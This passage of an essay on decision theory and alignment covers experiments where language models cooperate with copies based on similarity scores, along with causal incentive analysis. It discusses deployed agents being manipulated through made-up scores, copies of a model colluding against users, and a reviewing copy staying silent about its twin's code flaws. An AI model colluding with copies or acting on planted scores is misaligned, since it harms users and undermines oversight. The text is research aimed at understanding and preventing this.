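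Haiku used the similarity between the agents to argue for opposite choices. In one answer at 80% similarity, it calculated that cooperating was worth more on average and cooperated. In one answer at 100%, it argued that both agents reason identically, that defecting is the dominant choice for each, and that both will therefore defect. A causalist answers Hofstadter the same way. Very high similarity may have made this argument more likely, since it starts from the claim that the two agents will reach the same conclusion.

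### An equilibrium for similar players

Kundu and colleagues propose a formal account of how the cooperating models reason. Unlike the Nash equilibrium, their concept assumes that if one player switches, each of the others makes the same switch with probability b, which represents similarity, and otherwise does not change.

For two players, write u(x, y) for the payoff from playing x against y. If both are playing s, this is a *similarity equilibrium* when, for every alternative t:

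u(s, s) ≥ b × u(t, t) + (1 − b) × u(t, s)

When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are exact copies, and only strategies that do best when everyone follows them meet the condition.

For example, take the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. (The study's payoffs are all one point higher, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

- If both are defecting, each gets 0. Switching to cooperation is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1, which is a gain when b is above 50%.
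- If both are cooperating, each gets 1. Switching to defection is worth b × 0 + (1 − b) × 2 = 2 − 2b, which is a gain when b is below 50%.

Mutual defection is therefore stable below 50% similarity and mutual cooperation above it.

EDT's threshold for the same game was 75%, but that was the chance that the twin makes the same choice. The two numbers differ because they rest on different assumptions about what a dissimilar agent does. In the similarity equilibrium, an agent that doesn't copy the switch keeps doing what it did before. If similarity is instead the chance of choosing alike, an agent that doesn't match one's choice must do the opposite, so it cooperates if one defects.

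Both thresholds follow from the same requirement. A player loses one point by cooperating and gains two if the other player cooperates, so cooperating has the higher expected score under EDT only if it raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. If the other copies a switch with probability b, the increase is b. If the other makes the same choice with probability p, the increase is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which reaches 50 points when p is 75%.

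The table shows how many more points an EDT agent expects from cooperating than from defecting, depending on how it interprets the score.

| Similarity score | Other agent copies with this probability, and otherwise defects | Other agent chooses alike with this probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 100% | +1.0 | +1.0 |

At 60% and 70%, two models could both follow EDT and still make opposite choices if they interpreted a dissimilar agent's behavior differently. Most of the models that calculated payoffs assumed that a dissimilar agent would defect. Haiku used the other interpretation in its calculation at 80%, which put cooperating 0.2 points ahead. A model that defects at 60% is therefore not necessarily following causal decision theory.

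The account predicts several other results. When Gemini reasoned with high effort, it switched abruptly from defection to cooperation at around 50% similarity. Raising the value of the other player's cooperation from 2 points to 5 lowers the threshold to 20%, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 points is enough to make up for the one point given up by cooperating. In games where the other player's cooperation was worth more, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma nearly always cooperated once similarity reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%.

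It works less well with three players. In the study's public goods game, each player can put 1 point into a pot, which grows by half before the players share it equally. A player who contributes loses a net half point and gives half a point to each of the others, so the similarity threshold is again 50%. But Haiku never contributed, and DeepSeek and Gemma did so at most 42% of the time. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both other players will follow a player's switch, which may be why the models contributed so little. But a contributor breaks even when only one of the others follows and gains half a point when both do, and above 50% similarity, both are more likely to follow than neither.

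Some games also have no similarity equilibrium when b is between 0 and 1. One example is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win, −2 for a loss and 1 for a tie. If both players choose rock, each gets 1, but a player who switches to paper gets 2 − b on average, which is more. If both choose at random, each averages 1/3, but switching to rock does better because the other player might switch too and produce a tie.

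Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium among n players with equal pairwise similarity b falls short of the best common strategy by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range between the highest and lowest payoffs. At 95% similarity, this is 5% of the range for two players but 37% for ten. So the guarantee is much weaker when many AI agents interact, even if they are close to being copies.

### What the similarity score refers to

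An EDT agent should care about a similarity score only if the score is evidence of what the other agent will do in this game. To see whether models make this distinction, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten tests. Some tests were relevant, such as a set of Newcomb-like problems, but two compared only random coin tosses or die rolls.

The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Haiku responded even to scores from random tosses, and only DeepSeek and Gemma identified them as noise. When the random sequences matched completely, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to superstition, though a perfect match between two long random sequences would be reason to suspect that the agents had something in common.

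Other details of the prompt also affected the models' choices. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt gave scores as differences ("40% different" instead of "60% similar"), Haiku defected at every level and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. Haiku's cooperation no longer fell to zero at high similarity once the prompt named a test as the source of the score. Haiku's original curve comes from ten answers per level and one wording of the prompt, so its shape shouldn't be given much weight.

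In the last experiments, the researchers replaced invented scores with measured ones. They had five models answer 150 questions from each of four tests and calculated how often each pair agreed. They also had each model rate its similarity to the other model in the pair after reading that model's answers and explanations. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma with these scores. The table gives average points per player on the scale used above, where mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0.

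| Test behind the score | Score calculated from answers | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Personality questions | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam differed so much that the calculated similarity scores led to almost no cooperation. But when they read each other's explanations for those answers, they rated themselves as highly similar and mostly cooperated. They may have been responding to a shared style of reasoning, which language models often have even when they reach different conclusions. Because the payoffs depend on what the other agent decides, a shared style is a weak reason to cooperate.

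Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with made-up similarity scores, and that agents that really are similar might collude against their users. The experiments make the first danger plausible, since most of the models took the similarity score in the prompt as given.

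## Should alignment solutions have to be causal and logically consistent?

Developers who don't want their models to cooperate with copies, or to act on made-up similarity scores, might try to exclude acausal reasoning altogether. They could ask that alignment be "causal and logically consistent", but this phrase can mean at least four things.

| Requirement | What it excludes | What it still allows |
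|---|---|---|
| The AI counts only what its choices cause | Cooperating with a copy because the copy will probably choose alike | Cooperating because it values the copy's points, has read the copy's code, or may be inside a simulation |
| The developers' safety argument mentions only causal pathways | Arguments that rely on correlations between choices | AI systems with any decision theory |
| The AI never reasons from a logical impossibility | FDT as published | CDT, EDT, and suppositions that are false but possible |
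| The AI's beliefs and preferences contain no contradictions | Missing a consequence of one's own beliefs, or having circular preferences | Any self-consistent goal, including a harmful one |

### An AI that reasons causally

Xu and Hubinger wanted something close to this when they looked for a "dumb decision theory". Several safety methods work better if AI systems ignore correlations between their choices. CDT oracles answer honestly in cases where FDT oracles would hide designs for each other, and a CDT supervisor doesn't treat its own leniency as evidence that its copy will be lenient. CDT is also familiar. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that statistics, economics and many narrow AI systems already use it in some form.

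The same paper shows how someone could exploit a CDT agent. In its example, a researcher has the source code of a stock-trading AI and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the AI is sure to pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the AI at least $50 million, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, whereas an agent that would refuse to pay would never face the demand.

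An EDT agent would pay too, since by then it knows the virus is out. The example therefore counts against deciding only after seeing the threat. An agent could avoid that mistake and still reason causally.

### Whether a CDT agent would stay one

CDT agents would commit in advance to one-boxing, so an AI that starts with CDT and can edit its own code has a reason to replace CDT. *Son of CDT*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, explains why such an AI would not become a full FDT agent.

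Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. If a predictor examines the new program on Wednesday, the rewrite affects what goes into the opaque box, so the agent writes the new program to take one box in that case. But suppose a predictor examined the old program on Monday, worked out what the agent would turn itself into, and filled the box accordingly. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can change what is in the box, so the new program takes both boxes, however accurate the predictor is. Any programs that the new program goes on to write will also choose according to whether the predictor made its examination before or after Tuesday's rewrite.

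Timing matters in the same way for copies. If the agent rewrites itself before someone copies it, it can cause both copies to cooperate. If the copy already exists, a rewrite changes only one player, so CDT recommends defecting. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that a programmer who can change one agent's code after the copying should make that agent defect, but a programmer writing the code that both agents will run should not use CDT.

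A developer who wants causal reasoning to last must therefore control how the AI modifies itself and what it builds. The developer could prevent self-modification or use a theory such as LCDT, under which an agent usually sees no point in rewriting itself. Developers who accept CDT as the correct account of rational choice may likewise have reason under CDT to build an AI that doesn't follow it, if that AI will meet predictors later.

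In a 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that an agent's origins could still make it exploitable after a rewrite. Suppose two agents have to split $10. A CDT agent proposes a division, and if the other agent rejects it, both get nothing. The other agent follows an FDT-like theory and rejects any offer below $9.99, because it has worked out that a CDT agent will then offer that much. The CDT agent treats this policy as fixed and keeps one cent. It doesn't build a tougher successor either, because it expects the other agent to go on refusing lower offers.

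Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, replied that the exploiting agent would need a way to decide which agents count as successors of a CDT agent. Some humans already follow CDT, so almost any future AI might qualify. Yudkowsky thought that CDT agents would tend to build one particular algorithm, which others could recognize. Cohen expected the successor to depend on which opponents were likely to exist, and another participant suggested that it could hide its origins. Cohen also thought that the first very powerful AI, if aligned, could prevent such opponents from arising. He was more than 99% confident that an aligned superintelligence following CDT would be good enough.

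Cohen's last argument is strong if one AI gets far ahead of the rest, but much weaker if many AI systems from different developers have to bargain with each other, or if the opponent is already out of reach.

### Theories that are only partly causal

It isn't always clear which theories count as causal. Armstrong's *ACDT* (2020) describes a version of CDT in which the agent can learn that its decisions are linked to things that CDT treats as independent of them. The agent works as follows:

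1. Like a CDT agent, it draws a causal diagram and cuts the arrows that lead into its decision.
2. It adds possible arrows from its decision to every other part of the diagram.
3. It uses experience to find out which version of the diagram predicts best.
4. It chooses the act with the best effects in that version.

After a few rounds of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns that an arrow from its decision to the prediction makes its forecasts more accurate, so it takes one box. In the same way, it learns to cooperate with an identical copy and to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. In XOR blackmail, it may need more experience to learn that its decision is linked to the letter but not to the termites. It then refuses to pay. It doesn't normally pay in counterfactual mugging, because it has no decision to make if the coin lands heads. Armstrong takes no position on what the extra arrows represent.

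This method depends on feedback. Armstrong points out that the agent may never take up acausal trade, because it can't check whether a distant partner did its part. He adds that some people may see this as an advantage. Feedback can also mislead the agent if a predictor can't foresee the agent's experiments, as it misled Bell and colleagues' learners. *Embedded Agency* describes a woman applying to be a security guard, whose prospective employer can read her source code. She might get away with a random theft because the employer couldn't foresee it, but the employer wouldn't hire her if she had a settled habit of stealing.

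A developer who requires causal reasoning to prevent collusion would gain little from an ACDT agent, because it could learn to cooperate with its copies after playing against them a few times.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a different change to CDT, one that still counts only causal effects but also accounts for predictors and simulations, which AI systems are far more likely than people to face. Under Barnett's policy-based CDT, an agent considers what adopting a whole policy would cause, and does not update on some of its observations. Barnett thinks not updating is useful when an agent has to give others reliable assurances.

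*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* works out what a theory of this general kind recommends. Write D for the act and π for a policy. The agent picks the option with the highest value of:

- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), observations)
- policy-based CDT: E(U | do(policy = π))

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
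| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Policy-based CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

If a predictor bases the prediction on the agent's policy, a different policy would have led to a different prediction, so the policy causally affects the contents of the box. The twin's policy comes from the same source code, but changing one agent's policy does not physically change the other's.

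*Embedded Agency* uses a card game to show why an agent might ignore what it sees. Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When she has a low card, showing it brings her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. A CDT or EDT agent shows a low card, while a policy-based causal agent hides it, provided that Bob's expectations come from having studied the agent's policy.

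Policy-based CDT looks like a good compromise for developers, because an agent that follows it refuses to pay the researcher with the virus and can still defect against its copies. Whether it defects depends on what it considers its policy to be. It defects if it thinks of its policy as the computation inside one running copy, but cooperates if it thinks of its policy as the file of weights from which developers start every copy, because changing that file physically changes what all the copies do. Barnett discusses what a policy is and when it comes into existence, and developers who used the theory would have to settle both questions.

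### Safety arguments that use only causes

Developers can also use causal reasoning themselves, to work out what an AI will have an incentive to influence. The best-developed method is from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). It uses a diagram of the AI's decision, its utility and everything relevant in between, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. An AI has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if controlling it is a way for the AI to gain utility.

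Their example is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

posts → opinions → clicks

To illustrate the definition with made-up numbers, suppose calm posts get 30 clicks. Angry posts would get only 20 from the user as she is now, but they make her angrier, so they get 40. The system therefore shows angry posts. To test for an incentive, one keeps the angry posts but supposes her opinions are what they would have been after calm ones. Clicks then fall from 40 to 20. Since the system's effect on her opinions changes its expected reward, it has an incentive to control them.

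Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Angry posts then score 20 and calm posts 30, so the system shows calm ones. Changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward, but the system is still rewarded for choosing posts she likes. This works only if the separate model has not learned from clicks that earlier posts influenced. Developers could train it to predict how many clicks each post would get on its own.

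Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the utility through the thing in question. If there is no such chain, developers can rule out the incentive without knowing any of the numbers. The same diagrams can show whether an AI has a reason to respond to a shutdown button.

The method also has limits. Developers have to know the causal relationships, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The method also doesn't cover side effects, since a system with no incentive to change someone's opinions may still change them by accident.

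Copies create a different problem. Suppose two copies of a model review each other's code, and both programs contain a flaw. Each copy gains 1 point if it reports the other's flaw and loses 2 points if its own flaw is reported.

| | Other copy stays silent | Other copy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | −2 |
| Report | +1 | −1 |

Adding one point to each of these gives the payoffs of the earlier game between two copies of Kimi (+1, −1, +2 and 0), with staying silent in place of cooperating. In the causal diagram, both reports affect each copy's points, but no arrow connects the two reports. A developer would correctly conclude that neither copy has an incentive to influence what the other reports, and two CDT agents will both report. But an EDT agent will stay silent if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to make the same choice.

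*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows which arrow to add to a causal diagram for FDT agents. In a diagram of physical causes, the shared source code leads to both copies' policies, and neither policy affects the other. The diagram for FDT agents adds an arrow from one copy's policy to the other's, because changing how the source code behaves would change both. If developers treat the policy as the decision, the diagram then shows the incentive to collude as a chain of arrows from the first copy's policy, through the other copy's report, to the first copy's points.

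Nobody knows how to discover such logical arrows by experiment. EDT, however, only requires observing how similar agents behave, and the same paper suggests that an updateless version of EDT is probably good enough for analyzing the incentives of machine learning systems. Developers could run many pairs of copies of a model and record how often their choices match. They would then have to estimate how much of the correlation remains after conditioning on the information the model already has about its own habits.

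A purely causal safety argument is therefore sound for copies of an AI only if the AI reasons causally, or if acausal reasoning would lead to the same behavior. Kundu and colleagues' tests of models suggest that developers can't assume either condition holds. A safety argument that also covers correlated choices would work for more kinds of AI, without committing developers to the view that acausal reasoning is correct.

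### No reasoning from impossibilities

An AI can reason from a false premise without reasoning from a logically impossible one. For example, developers might tell it to plan as if it could not bribe or threaten anyone. That premise is false, but it involves no contradiction. Taylor objects to FDT because it considers worlds in which a known program returns something other than its actual output, and those worlds are contradictory. Her objection also supports requiring alignment solutions to be logically consistent.

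The requirement has little downside if developers don't want the AI to follow FDT anyway. But it doesn't guarantee that the AI will reason sensibly about alternatives. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is nearly sure it will take the left path. It can imagine going right without contradiction, because a cosmic ray might damage its circuits. But if a cosmic ray has made it go right, it is probably malfunctioning in other ways too, so it expects going right to turn out badly. The agent may keep going left for this reason alone, even if the right path is better.

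### Why complete consistency is out of reach

An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with C, it will pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again and is three cents poorer.

Beliefs can have the same defect. Suppose an agent gives one mathematical claim a probability of 60% and another 40%, not knowing that the two are equivalent. Someone who has proved the equivalence sells the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the first claim is true, then pays the agent 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the second is true. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses 20 cents whether the claims are true or false.

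An agent could protect itself completely only by knowing every consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* explains why no real agent can know them all. A person playing a video game can in principle hold the whole game in mind and doesn't have to model herself. An AI in the real world is smaller than the world and part of it, so a complete model of the world would have to fit inside the AI and also describe the AI, including the model itself.

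Even with unlimited memory, no computer program can assign probabilities that agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. This follows from a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. An AI must therefore use probabilities that contain hidden inconsistencies. If it starts with a rough guess and updates whenever it proves something, its beliefs may swing back and forth instead of settling, because none of its initial hypotheses is fully correct. Logical induction avoids this by protecting the AI only against bets that an efficient program could find.

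A similar difficulty arises when an AI relies on a later version of itself. By Löb's theorem, a consistent agent can't prove that whatever it proves is true, so it can't justify trusting its successor by proving that its own reasoning is sound. If it trusts its successor without justification, it may put off a task forever, because each version expects a later one to do it.

People's goals are inconsistent. *Embedded Agency* compares an advanced AI that serves people to an adult who tries to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense, or give different answers depending on how the adult asks. An AI that served only consistent goals would have to ignore or reinterpret much of what people want.

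Developers can reasonably ask an AI to correct contradictions once it finds them, and to avoid the ones that others could easily exploit. But this would improve the AI's competence more than its motives, because an AI that wants only paperclips can be perfectly consistent.

### Whether alignment needs decision theory

Some researchers have wanted to solve decision theory before anyone builds powerful AI. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that developers who can't say what the best decision would be, even in principle, are probably not ready to build systems that approximate it. Testing isn't enough, because an AI may meet situations its programmers never imagined. In one experiment, an algorithm for evolving an oscillating circuit used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit alone would not have revealed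 this solution. Dai has also raised the worry that an AI with a flawed decision theory might give in to acausal threats, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs.

There are at least two reasons to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent AI could find and fix these flaws itself. First, a CDT agent would not regard the dividing line it leaves in its successors as a flaw. Second, Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that if people don't know how to solve a philosophical problem, they are unlikely to know which program would solve it for them.

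Dai disagreed in 2019, arguing that any theory people choose now may have flaws, so it might be better for an AI to work on philosophy first and hold off on using any particular theory for its decisions. But he also sees a serious risk that the AI will do the philosophy badly. He is less worried that it would settle on CDT than that it would make subtler mistakes. For example, it might spend so long simulating another agent that the other agent gains by committing to a one-sided deal.

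In 2018, Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a different reason for the research. He said MIRI's researchers studied decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination showed that people did not understand good reasoning very well, not because they were trying to make AI systems follow a particular theory. He compared the situation to designing a system that reasons with probabilities. Someone who did not know probability theory might manage it by trial and error, but would find it hard to predict which designs would work or to identify the causes of failures.

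A machine learning researcher found this sensible but doubted it would help with the first powerful systems. UDT and logical induction do little to explain the Go program AlphaGo, and the same might be true of its successors. Developers could instead align those systems by more direct methods and then use them to help with the theory. Rice and Manheim (2022) call highly reliable agent design, the broader approach that MIRI championed, one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches in AI safety.

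Today's language models make this skepticism look partly right. Developers built them without a finished decision theory, and none of the proposed theories describes exactly how the models choose. But the models do face copies of themselves and reason about what that implies. Oesterheld, Cooper and others measure the models' attitudes and study how training changes them, without having to settle which theory is right.

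Yudkowsky advised keeping a first powerful AI away from most of these questions. He thought developers might safely use a CDT agent for a limited task if it considered only things close to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every area, and could not freely modify itself. He still wanted its developers to understand the more sophisticated theories, so they would know which restrictions the AI needed. Similarly, he would trust a programmer to choose a simple sorting method only if she understood the more complicated one she was rejecting.

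One commenter in a later discussion compared decision theories to values, since intelligent agents may not all converge on the same one. Another thought this went too far and expected a good deal of convergence under the right conditions. If the comparison holds, developers could treat decision theory as they might treat values, by building AI systems that avoid acts which depend on a theory people might reject on reflection, and that help people think the question through. Avoiding such acts would be easiest with distant agents, because an AI can decline to trade with them. It would be harder when an AI reviews the work of its own copy, because it has to either report a flaw or stay silent, and the right choice may depend on the decision theory. Developers would have to decide in advance what they want the AI to do in such cases.
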